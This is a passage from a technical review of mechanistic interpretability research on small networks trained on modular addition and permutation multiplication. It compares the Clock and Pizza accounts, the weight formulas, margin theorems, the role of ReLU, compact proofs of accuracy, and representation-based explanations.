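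They then compared the isolated circles' logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99.2% to 99.3% of the variance in Model A's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The 75% is weaker evidence than it seems because the two formulas overlap heavily. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that Clock waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits made from the Pizza formula. The near-perfect Pizza fit is stronger evidence, but it may not hold for every network with constant attention, since Yip and colleagues found that the Clock formula fit theirs better.

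### Two measures for sorting networks

Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify hundreds of networks without inspecting each one, so they turned their observations about Models A and B into two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how the two inputs influence a logit. The gradient ∂Q/∂Eₐ is the direction in which a small change to a's embedding Eₐ raises the logit fastest, and ∂Q/∂E_b is the same for b. The measure is the average cosine similarity of the two gradients over a set S of triples (a, b, c):

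s = (1/|S|) · Σ sim(∂Q(a,b,c)/∂Eₐ, ∂Q(a,b,c)/∂E_b)

Similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A network that uses only the sum of the embeddings scores 1, because making the same change to either embedding has the same effect. On 100 random triples each, Model A scored 99.37% and Model B scored 33.36%.

For a pure Clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(2πk(a−b)/59), which averages to zero over all pairs. Model B's score is therefore far from a Pizza's but also not close to an ideal Clock's.

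Distance irrelevance looks only at correct answers. Let L(a, b) be the logit that the network gives to the correct answer for a + b. Then

q = [(1/59) · Σ_d std of L(a, a+d) over all a] / [std of L(a, b) over all pairs],

where d runs over the 59 possible differences and std is the standard deviation. The numerator measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference. If the difference alone determines the logit, q is 0. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues give 0 to 0.4 as typical for a Pizza and 0.4 to 1 for a Clock.

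Distance irrelevance is undefined for a pure Clock, which gives every correct answer the same logit, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. In a real network, a high score therefore means that the variation in the correct logits, which a pure Clock would not have, depends little on the difference between the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a Pizza, and gradient symmetricity near 1 as a reason to rule out the Clock. Neither rule positively identifies a Clock.

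### Turning attention up and down

With these measures, Zhong and colleagues could study networks between Model A and Model B. They mixed learned and constant attention according to

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where M is the learned attention matrix, J is a matrix of ones, and α runs from 0 (Model A) to 1 (Model B). Among networks of Model A's size, those with low α mostly scored as Pizzas and those with high α as Clocks, with a fairly sharp transition. In wider networks the transition came at a higher α. Their explanation is that widening a network strengthens its linear layers more than its attention, because each attention weight is still a single number.

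Networks with learned attention don't always score as Clocks, however. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues trained a network with full attention and a width of 1,024 that had a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which makes it a Pizza by their definition. In a network with full attention, they also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in training that then faded. They suggest that some networks are hybrids, in which different circles work in different ways.

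These results cover only the minority of networks with circular embeddings, a share that was even smaller among transformers with two to four layers (6% to 12%). Some of the excluded networks produced lines or looping curves when plotted. McCracken and colleagues attribute such shapes to plotting two directions that belong to different frequencies. That probably explains many of the odd plots, but it does not explain why the networks were excluded, because the circularity test scores each direction separately and would not reject a network for such a mismatch.

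### One template for both

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two versions of a single procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, the remainders on division by those numbers determine the answer. For example, with modulus 91 = 7 × 13, the numbers that leave 3 when divided by 7 form one coset, those that leave 10 when divided by 13 form another, and only 10 is in both.

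A prime such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so McCracken and colleagues define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for one frequency. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves it one place round the circle, because 17 × 7 is one more than 2 × 59. The numbers 45, 52, 0, 7 and 14 are therefore next to each other on the circle and form an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one approximate coset, and adding up the scores from all the frequencies picks out the number that is in all of these sets.

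This is where their logarithmic bound on the number of frequencies, mentioned earlier, comes from. If a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, McCracken and colleagues calculate that the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than δm with probability at least ρ when

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For an even chance and a δ of about 0.16, this simplifies to m > ln n, or about 4.1 for modulus 59 and 8.5 for modulus 4,999. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which they admit is a poor approximation away from the peak, so the exact numbers deserve less trust than the logarithmic growth. They counted frequencies in trained networks with moduli up to 4,013 for transformers and 4,999 for fully connected networks, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts closely.

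Their account of single hidden units is simple too. In the first layer, the input to a unit's ReLU step is approximately

cos(2πka/n + φ) + cos(2πkb/n + ψ),

one wave in a plus one wave in b, with a frequency k and phases φ and ψ for each unit. They call this a simple neuron. When they replaced the first-layer units of one-layer transformers with fitted waves of this kind, accuracy stayed at 100% over a wide range of training settings. This seems to contradict Nanda and colleagues, who described the units with squares and products of waves, but Nanda and colleagues fitted the units' outputs. The ReLU step bends a simple wave into one that contains such products, so both descriptions can be right.

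The template is so general that some of its success is weak evidence for it. McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons respond only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem, because a wave is positive on an arc of its circle and an approximate coset is an arc. Their results for modulus 66, which, unlike 59, has nontrivial factors, are more informative. Networks of every type they tried tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, as expected if the networks were doing something like the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

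This template is compatible with the original distinction. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they write that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can implement the template.

### A disc in both networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations*, by mostly the same researchers, goes further and argues that the two circuits are the same. It groups all hidden units that share a frequency and studies their ReLU inputs together. For each pair (a, b), a group's ReLU inputs are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all 3,481 pairs form a shape.

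The paper proves a theorem about this shape under three assumptions. Every unit in the group is a simple neuron, so its input is a wave in a plus a wave in b. The phases φ and ψ follow the same probability distribution, which is reasonable because a + b = b + a. And the phases are spread out rather than confined to a few values. (The formal condition asks for a spread with positive area, which would exclude the equal-phase case below, but the proof doesn't need that much.)

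If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the unit's input can be rewritten as

(cos θₐ + cos θ_b)·cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b)·sin φ, with θₐ = 2πka/59 and θ_b = 2πkb/59.

If φ and ψ are equal, every unit combines the same two numbers in its own proportions. These numbers are the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. The points therefore lie on a flat disc, however many units there are. If φ and ψ differ, the units combine four numbers, cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b. These trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. Adding the two circles' coordinates flattens the torus into the disc.

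The Clock would require the units to receive cos(θₐ + θ_b) and sin(θₐ + θ_b), which no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b can produce. The theorem rules the Clock out because it assumes simple neurons, which contain no products. The case against the Clock therefore depends on whether real units are simple neurons.

Much of the evidence suggests that they are, at least approximately. The researchers downloaded Models A and B and analysed one frequency group in each. In both groups, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same disc. Model B's units also responded most strongly when a and b were close, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as the distinguishing feature of a Pizza. A fully connected network that receives the two embeddings side by side, instead of their sum, produced a torus, with four directions each accounting for about a quarter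 of the variance.

The researchers then trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which input pair activated each hidden unit most. Units with equal phases peak where a = b, and the peaks clustered around that line in both kinds of transformer. By a standard measure, the distance between the two transformers' peak distributions was only 0.034, compared with at least 0.17 between either transformer and the side-by-side network.

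A further test uses Betti numbers, which count the separate pieces, loops and enclosed hollows of a shape. A disc has the numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). The researchers estimated them with persistent homology, which links nearby points and looks for holes that survive as the linking distance grows. Across 100 seeds per design, the first layers of both kinds of transformer mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc. This is weaker evidence than the direct measurement of the released models, because any solid shape without holes has the same numbers. Persistent homology also tends to miss small holes, and the researchers attribute some of the disc results in the logits to this.

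From all this the paper concludes that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

### Where the two sides disagree

Part of the dispute is over how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover, which no experiment can settle. Both sides agree that the networks place numbers on circles, use a few frequencies, and give the highest score to the candidate whose angle matches a + b. Models A and B share an algorithm if that description is enough to define one, but they may not if the definition also includes how the network combines the two angles.

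The newer evidence is better, however, on the factual question of what enters Model B's ReLU layer. Zhong and colleagues took the Clock label for Model B from Nanda and colleagues' account of a similar transformer, and their own tests mainly showed how Model B differs from Model A. If attention did the Clock's multiplication, the ReLU units should receive the angle of the sum, but their inputs form a disc of added embeddings.

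The two models still differ. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each model to one circle, only Model A failed at certain differences between the inputs. A pure disc would give Model B blind spots too, because inputs on opposite sides of the circle land near the centre. Learned attention probably adds a small signal that lets Model B handle these inputs. Such a signal could matter a great deal near the centre, where the disc's coordinates are close to zero, and still account for less than 1% of the variance. *On the geometry and topology of representations* reports something similar in networks with learned attention, where some first-layer units also contain a term that depends on a + b. It describes attention there as a weak nonlinearity. A direct test would be to remove that term from Model B and isolate the circles again.

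The paper also recalculated gradient symmetricity, using all 205,379 triples instead of 100. The scores of the two kinds of transformer overlapped, but the distance between their distributions was 0.775, which the paper's own table classes as a very strong difference. For distance irrelevance, it was 0.208. The paper nevertheless describes the two kinds as very close under all metrics. It also concludes from the gradient symmetricity scores that neither kind simply adds vectors, which is hard to reconcile with its main argument. The retrained networks differed from those of Zhong and colleagues in weight decay, batch size and data split, so we can't tell from them how common each pattern was in the original experiments.

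*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, a shorter and more moderate account from the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues), reports that both architectures contain both motifs, with Pizza-like units in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and the logits. This fits the evidence better than the claim that the Clock never occurs. The pure Clock, in which attention does all the multiplying, now has little support, but learned attention seems to do some of it, and the amount varies from network to network.

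### Scores calibrated on two networks

Zhong and colleagues calibrated the two measures on Models A and B, whose labels they had inferred from the same features that the measures capture. If Model B is not a Clock, a high distance irrelevance shows only that a network is unlike Model A. Zhong and colleagues also give the cut-off as 0.4 in one place but use 0.6 in another.

The side-by-side network scores high on distance irrelevance and low on gradient symmetricity, which would make it a Clock, but its first layer forms a torus, which matches neither a Clock nor a Pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* suggests that both measures only detect whether the phases for a and b differ. That is a narrower property than which algorithm the network uses.

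Researchers still use distance irrelevance to identify algorithms, for example in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026). The paper tests whether the training rule affects how many neurons a solution uses. Its modulo-31 networks have two fully connected hidden layers of 256 neurons each. In ordinary training, some neurons receive much larger gradients than others, and those with small gradients fall out of use. When the researchers rescaled the gradients to be the same size for every neuron in the first layer, the effective number of neurons in use in that layer rose from about 154 to 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

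The spread-out networks were more robust to random deletion of units. The concentrated ones learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs against 1,540, largely because they could use their spare units for it. The size of the circuit that a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how the network was trained.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* claims that the algorithm stayed the same throughout, so it had to show that the new training rules had not produced Pizzas. The Clock and Pizza formulas overlap too much for a comparison of their fit to show this, but two other results together rule out the Pizza convincingly. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 for the main training rules, and adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits.

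The networks' high distance irrelevance doesn't show that they are Clocks, because a 31 × 31 table of random numbers would also score about 0.98. The networks also receive their two inputs side by side, and networks with that design tend to score high anyway. The Clock's waves explained only 57% of the variance in the logits after ordinary training and 42% after rescaling.

Other checks give better support for a shared algorithm. The fitted formula on its own classified every unseen pair correctly under both rules. Logits from networks trained under different rules also correlated about as strongly (0.43 to 0.47) as logits from two ordinarily trained networks with different starting weights (0.45). This evidence concerns frequencies and output scores, where Models A and B also agree, and doesn't show how each network combines its two inputs.

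## Fully connected networks: exact weights and the work of the ReLU layer

Both sides of the Clock and Pizza dispute inferred a mechanism from trained weights. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) instead gives a formula for the weights of a network that adds modulo p. A network built from that formula needs no reverse engineering, so it is the closest case so far to a mechanism known in advance.

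### Weights from a formula

Gromov's network has no attention and no trained embeddings. Each hidden unit has its own weight for every value of a and every value of b. It adds the weights for the given a and b, then squares the sum instead of applying ReLU as most other networks do. The formula gives each unit a frequency k and two random phases, φ and ψ. The unit's weights are cos(2πka/p + φ) for the first input and cos(2πkb/p + ψ) for the second. Its output weight for a candidate answer c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ).

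Write x for the angle 2πka/p + φ and y for 2πkb/p + ψ. The unit then computes

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½·cos 2x + ½·cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y).

The useful term is cos(x + y), because its angle contains a + b. Squaring supplies the multiplication that a weighted sum can't. But it also produces cos(x − y), which depends on the difference between the inputs, and three other terms that don't help.

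The phases remove these unwanted terms. Multiplying cos(x + y) by the output weight gives two waves, and in one of them the phases cancel, leaving ½·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). Every other wave keeps a phase. The unwanted cos(x − y), for example, becomes two waves with leftover phases of 2φ and −2ψ. Across many units with the same frequency and random phases, the waves with leftover phases are out of step and nearly cancel, while the useful wave is the same in every unit and adds up in full.

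The formula uses every frequency. With modulus 97 there are 48 frequencies, and their cosines sum to 48 for the correct answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. In the five-frequency transformer that adds modulo 113, by contrast, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored about half as much as the correct one.

The cancellation is only approximate when the number of units is finite, so accuracy rises with width. In Gromov's experiments, the same weights also worked with ReLU in place of squaring, although they needed more units. Gromov had no proof of this, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for odd primes, the probability of a correct prediction tends to 1 as the number of units grows.

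### Trained weights against the formula

Gromov then trained the same kind of network on about half of all pairs, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked. Most of each unit's weights followed a wave of a single frequency. The phases also came close to meeting the formula's condition, with the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase clustering tightly around zero. The clustering was even tighter with AdamW, a more elaborate training method. Nothing in the network's design forces this relation between the phases, so it is good evidence that training finds something like the formula.

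The trained weights match the formula only approximately, with some noise at other frequencies. Trained networks also reach 100% accuracy with fewer units than the formula needs, because training can adjust the phases to cancel better than random ones do. The difference is larger on a related task, (a + b)² modulo p. Most squares have two square roots, and the adapted formula can encode only one of them, so it gets about 51% of the answers right. The trained network's activations show both roots.

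Gromov nevertheless claimed "complete interpretability" of what the network had learned. Yip and colleagues object that a network may not follow the formula even if each unit's weights have roughly one frequency. The phase measurements address part of this objection. Replacing the trained weights with fitted waves and measuring the network's accuracy would address it more strongly, but Gromov did not do this.

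The formula also relies on separate weights for the two inputs. In the networks that *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* analyses, a and b share one set of weights, so φ and ψ are equal. The phases then also drop out of the waves from cos 2x and cos 2y, so these waves no longer cancel. The paper proves that with squaring and perfectly balanced phases, the scores have false peaks at 2a and 2b. With modulus 23 and inputs 3 and 8, the correct answer, 11, scores 10.5 on a suitable scale, while 6 and 16 score 4.75 each and all the others −1. The network still answers correctly, but its scores lack the single peak that Gromov's formula gives.

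### Why all the frequencies appear

A network can get every sum right without using waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, constructed one that is a look-up table. It has two squaring units for each pair (a, b), and their outputs cancel on every input except that pair, where they add up to 1 for the correct answer. For modulus 71 this takes 10,082 units. Each unit's weights are spread evenly over all frequencies.

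To explain why training doesn't produce such a table, Morwani and colleagues studied the margin, which is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score on the input where that gap is smallest. Scaling up any network's weights can enlarge its margin, so a fair comparison holds the total size of the weights fixed. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised training loss approach the largest margin possible for a fixed weight size.

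Morwani and colleagues proved that, with squaring as the activation function and at least 4(p − 1) units, every network with the largest margin has units that each use a single frequency, with phases that satisfy the same condition as in Gromov's formula. They also proved that every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one unit of such a network.

The first property holds because a unit contributes more to the margin when it concentrates on one frequency. Averaged over all inputs and wrong answers, its contribution at each frequency is the product of the sizes of its three sets of weights at that frequency. If a unit splits its weights equally between two frequencies while keeping their total size, each of the three sizes shrinks by a factor of √2. The contribution at each frequency is then 0.35 of the single-frequency value, and the two together reach only 0.71.

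The second property, that no frequency is missing, follows from the scores of the wrong answers. The correct score's gap to the highest wrong score is never larger than its gap to the average wrong score, and the two gaps are equal only when all wrong answers tie. The network with the largest margin reaches this tie. A list of scores with one peak and p − 1 equal values contains every frequency, so the network must use them all.

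The experiments agree with the theorem. Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units to add modulo 71. In networks with a squaring activation, nearly every unit learned a single frequency, and the units were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. ReLU networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, gave similar results, though a typical unit had only about 90% of its power at its main frequency. The proof also extends to permutations of three, four or five objects, where irreducible representations replace frequencies and all of them except the trivial one appear.

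Others have found the same spread. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of more than two numbers. Their 2,944-unit network, trained to add four numbers modulo 47, covered all 23 frequencies almost evenly. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports an even spread in a 1,024-unit network for addition modulo 15.

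The theorem assumes that the network is trained on the complete table and that the size of its weights is measured by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding the results. It describes the best possible network but doesn't show that gradient descent will reach it.

### Competition between frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, from February 2026, addresses that gap by following the weights during training. At the start, a unit's random weights contain every frequency. For each one, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and Δ the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. (The target is twice the phase because both inputs share the same weights.) With squaring and very small starting weights, the sizes grow at approximately the rates

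dα/dt = 2p·α·β·cos Δ

dβ/dt = p·α²·cos Δ.

Neither equation has terms for the other frequencies or the other units. While the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so each wave grows independently. If two frequencies start at the same size, one with a mismatch of 10 degrees initially grows about twice as fast as one with a mismatch of 60 degrees, because cos Δ is 0.98 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The mismatch also shrinks during training, and faster when the waves are larger, so a small early lead becomes a very large one.

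The paper calls this a lottery ticket mechanism. It proves that if all frequencies in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch will dominate with high probability. The starting phases are random, so each frequency has the same chance of dominating any given unit, and a wide layer ends up with all of them. In the paper's main experiment, a ReLU network with 512 units covered all 11 frequencies for modulus 23.

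The proofs cover only the early stage of training and mostly assume a squaring activation. The paper describes squaring as unstable in practice because a few units whose phases happen to be favorable outgrow the rest. ReLU trains more reliably, but its units keep the single-frequency pattern only approximately, with small waves at multiples of each unit's main frequency.

When part of the table is held out, competition produces an imperfect version of the same solution. One such network, trained on 75% of the pairs, first learned the sums that appeared in training in both orders, while its accuracy on training sums that appeared in only one order fell to zero. It then memorised the sums that appeared in one order. By then it also answered unseen pairs correctly if the reversed pair was in the training data, but it failed on all other unseen pairs. Each unit already had a leading frequency,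 but noise at other frequencies still caused errors.

### Why trained embeddings come with few frequencies

This theory does not explain the transformers described earlier, which use only a few of the available frequencies. The transformer that adds modulo 113 uses five of 56, and most of the 151 transformers that Yip and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 use three to five of 29. These transformers have trained embeddings, while the theory assumes that each unit has its own weight for every number.

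*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that first-layer units in fully connected networks are close to one wave in a plus one wave in b, with or without trained embeddings, so the form of the units doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Lack of space doesn't explain it either, because an embedding of 128 numbers has room for a cosine and a sine at all 56 frequencies, which takes 112.

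Using few frequencies also seems to make less efficient use of a network's units. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tested networks built directly from the formula, with modulus 23 and 128 units of fixed size. Their average loss was 0.029 with four frequencies and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11.

One possible reason is that all units take their input from the same embedding table. A frequency that becomes larger than the others in the table is also larger in every unit's input, so frequencies may compete once across the whole network instead of separately in each unit. Weight decay would then shrink the frequencies that few units use. This conjecture fits the results, but neither the margin theorem nor the analysis of training dynamics tests it. The modulo-31 networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* also rely on a small set of input frequencies, so the pattern is not limited to these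 transformers.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the same puzzle in terms of neural collapse, a general theory of how classifiers arrange their classes. The theory predicts that the representations of p answers will spread over p − 1 dimensions, exactly the number that all (p − 1)/2 frequencies need. Yet researchers usually describe trained networks with embeddings as forming a two-dimensional circle or, in the transformers above, a few such circles.

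### How ReLU can stand in for squaring

Gromov's derivation depends on squaring, but most networks in this research use ReLU. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, x², x⁴, x⁸ or eˣ. With the odd functions x and x³, it fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. This suggests that the network relies on the even part of ReLU.

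The functions that work all have an even part, one that takes the same value at x and −x, while x and x³ have none. ReLU equals x/2 + |x|/2, and its even part, |x|/2, can evidently replace a square. This doesn't explain how a layer of such units produces the angle of a + b.

Yip and colleagues worked out what the ReLU layer does in transformers whose attention is fixed to weight a and b equally. Fixed attention only averages, so these networks are in effect fully connected, with trained embeddings followed by a layer of 512 ReLU units and an output layer. Like the networks that Zhong and colleagues called Pizzas, they feed the ReLU layer the midpoint of the embeddings of a and b at each key frequency k. The midpoint's direction is t = πk(a+b)/59, which is half the required angle.

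Yip and colleagues found two regularities in the weights. First, each unit's output phase is twice its input phase. A unit with input phase φ receives a value proportional to cos(t − φ), and its output weight for candidate c is close to cos(θ − 2φ), where θ = 2πkc/59. Second, the phases of the units at each frequency are spread around the whole circle.

If there were infinitely many units with evenly spread phases, their total contribution to the score of c would be an integral over φ:

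∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ))·cos(θ − 2φ) dφ, over a full turn.

Now measure each unit's phase from the midpoint's direction by setting u = φ − t. The second factor becomes cos(2t − θ + 2u), which equals cos(2t − θ)·cos 2u − sin(2t − θ)·sin 2u. The sine part cancels, because units at u and −u contribute equal amounts with opposite signs. ReLU removes the half turn where cos u is negative, so what remains is

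cos(2t − θ) · ∫ cos u·cos 2u du, with u running from −π/2 to π/2.

Since cos u·cos 2u = ½·(cos u + cos 3u), and the integrals of cos u and cos 3u over this half turn are 2 and −2/3, the result is ½·(2 − 2/3) = 2/3. The layer's output is therefore

(2/3)·cos(2t − θ) = (2/3)·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/59),

multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The angle has doubled from t to 2t, as required. If the midpoint lies on the wrong side of the centre, the opposite half of the units respond instead. The result is the same, because cos 2u repeats after half a turn.

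A real layer has a finite number of units, so it approximates the integral with a sum, in which each unit acts like one rectangle under a curve. Twelve units with evenly spaced phases are enough to give a factor between 0.64 and 0.72, depending on the inputs, compared with the exact value of 0.667.

### How well the integral fits

Yip and colleagues examined one network in detail, with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. They computed the difference between the sum and the integral for every input and divided it by the average size of the integral. The resulting error was between 3% and 5% at each frequency. This is direct evidence about the step that Nanda and colleagues left unexplained.

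The phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, making them about as uneven as the gaps between random angles. The sum is still accurate because there are so many units.

The fit also varies from network to network. Of the 151 networks, each trained with a different seed, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit, apart from units dominated by a constant. Among those 100, the errors were below 10% for 295 of 358 combinations of network and frequency. The account therefore describes most of the networks well, but about a third did not meet the frequency-matching condition.

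It also explains why the logits of these supposed Pizzas fit the Clock formula better. Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. For the contribution of |x|/2 alone, the Pizza formula explains 99% of the variance and the Clock formula 85%, as expected of a Pizza. The contribution of x/2 comes largely from a second, weaker wave in most units, at twice the unit's main frequency. This wave compensates for the blind spots of averaging, as the extra circles do in Model A. Adding the two contributions makes the logits depend less on a − b, so they resemble a Clock's even though no unit multiplies sines and cosines.

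### Compact proofs

Yip and colleagues wanted more than a close fit, so they tested their account with a method that several of them had developed earlier. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps prove that the network reaches some minimum accuracy over all inputs, using less computation than trying them all.

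Such a proof consists of a calculation on the weights and a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the true accuracy. The explanation determines which calculation to do. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but it will be weak. An ordinary ablation might set the unexplained parts of a network to zero, but a proof has to hold even if they take the values that lower accuracy the most.

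Gross and colleagues tried the method on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks have one attention head and no hidden layer. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. They turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Three of them appear here with their average results.

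| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking even those one by one | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes even less computation but guarantees much lower accuracy, because the explanation doesn't describe the weights exactly. Most of the loss comes from small unexplained errors. In the real network these largely offset each other, but a proof that can't show this has to add up their worst cases. For this reason, some strategies guaranteed almost zero accuracy even though the networks were nearly perfect.

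By this standard, a complete table of a network's outputs is not an explanation, because making it saves no computation. A table also doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Morwani and colleagues' look-up network and a trained network that uses waves have identical tables of answers for modulus 71, but only the first looks sums up. Yip and colleagues make this criticism of earlier accounts of the ReLU layer, in which researchers established what the layer does by evaluating it on every pair of inputs.

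### What the proof about the ReLU layer guarantees

The integral gives a bound on the error with less computation than brute force. The curve under which the units place their rectangles has a slope of at most 2, so a unit's rectangle can be wrong only by an amount that depends on its width and its distance from the unit's phase. Adding up these amounts, plus a correction for output phases that are not exactly twice the input phase, bounds the error for every a, b and c at once. The time this takes grows with the number of hidden units plus p, while the time to run every pair through the layer grows with p² times the size of the layer's weight matrices. Yip and colleagues give only these growth rates, not times in seconds. Brute force is already quick for modulus 59, so the saving matters as a measure of understanding.

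The guarantees are much looser than the actual errors:

| Frequency | Actual relative error | Proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A limit below 1 is informative, because estimating the integral as zero would give a relative error of 1. But these limits are 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof has to assume that the uneven gaps between phases all add to the error, whereas in the network an excess of units in one place partly offsets a shortage next to it. Yip and colleagues don't know how to use this offsetting in a proof that takes little computation. Gross and colleagues had a similar difficulty with their small errors.

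The limits also apply only to the |x|/2 half of ReLU. Yip and colleagues treat the other half separately, which is legitimate because it is linear and so easy to summarise. When they applied the method to ReLU as a whole, the best limit was worse than the estimate of zero at frequency 12 and only slightly to moderately better at the other three frequencies.

The proofs also do not guarantee that the network adds correctly. An error of up to 70% in a wave could change which answer scores highest, and a complete proof would also have to cover the secondary waves, the linear half and the path that bypasses the ReLU layer. Yip and colleagues leave such a proof to future work. The 3 to 5% error that they measured by brute force is therefore stronger support for their account than the proofs are. However, a team that included Gross has obtained compact proofs of accuracy for networks that multiply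 permutations.

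## Multiplying permutations: representations or cosets

Permutations don't fit on a circle as numbers do, because the order of multiplication matters. Two research teams have disagreed about what a network uses instead. Both trained networks with the fully connected design introduced earlier to multiply the permutations in S₅. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies them. A year later Stander and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI, concluded that it sorts permutations into cosets and multiplies no matrices except those of the sign representation, which are single numbers.

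### Multiplying matrices and taking the trace

The algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, group composition via representations, works for any finite group and any representation ρ:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹). This is the character of abc⁻¹.

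If c is correct, abc⁻¹ is the identity, and the trace of a d × d identity matrix is d. No other element can score higher, because multiplying an element of a finite group by itself enough times gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix all have size 1. The d eigenvalues add up to d only if each equals 1. The correct answer therefore scores higher than every other answer if the representation is faithful, meaning that it gives each element a different matrix.

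For addition modulo p, ρ(a) is the rotation by 2πka/p. Multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b) adds the two angles, and the trace comes out as

tr ρ(abc⁻¹) = 2·cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

which is twice the Clock algorithm's score for one frequency. On this view, a network's key frequencies are simply the irreducible representations it has picked.

S₅ has seven irreducible representations: the trivial one, the sign, two of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. One of the four-dimensional ones, the standard representation, comes from splitting the 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates, as for S₃. Multiplying its matrices by the sign gives the other, called standard-sign. Each matrix entry has one value for each group element, which makes a list of 120 numbers. There are 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120 such lists, so combinations of them can describe any set of weights on the group,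 as waves can on a clock.

### The evidence for matrices

Chughtai and colleagues analysed one network in detail. Its embeddings consisted almost entirely of two representations, the standard (93%) and the sign (7%), which also made up 94% of the output weights. These matrices could have had rank 120, but 17 directions were enough, 16 for the standard representation and one for the sign.

The hidden units also fell into separate groups. Seven used only the sign representation, 119 used only the standard representation, and two never fired. In the standard units, the separate inputs ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77% of the variance and the product ρ(ab) for only 11%. The researchers could still recover the full 4 × 4 matrices ρ(ab) from the activations with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. The two characters explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits.

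They then removed or replaced parts of the computation:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Hidden layer replaced by the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Sign part of ρ(ab) removed | 0.0009 |
| Standard part of ρ(ab) removed | 7.55 |
| Only the unexplained 6% of the output weights kept | 4.80 |

Guessing at random among 120 answers gives a loss of 4.79. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) from the hidden layer changed nothing, so only the small part for ρ(ab) seems to matter.

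For the sign, the multiplication can be written out in full. Let s and t be the signs of a and b, each 1 or −1. Then

|s + t| − |s − t| = 2st,

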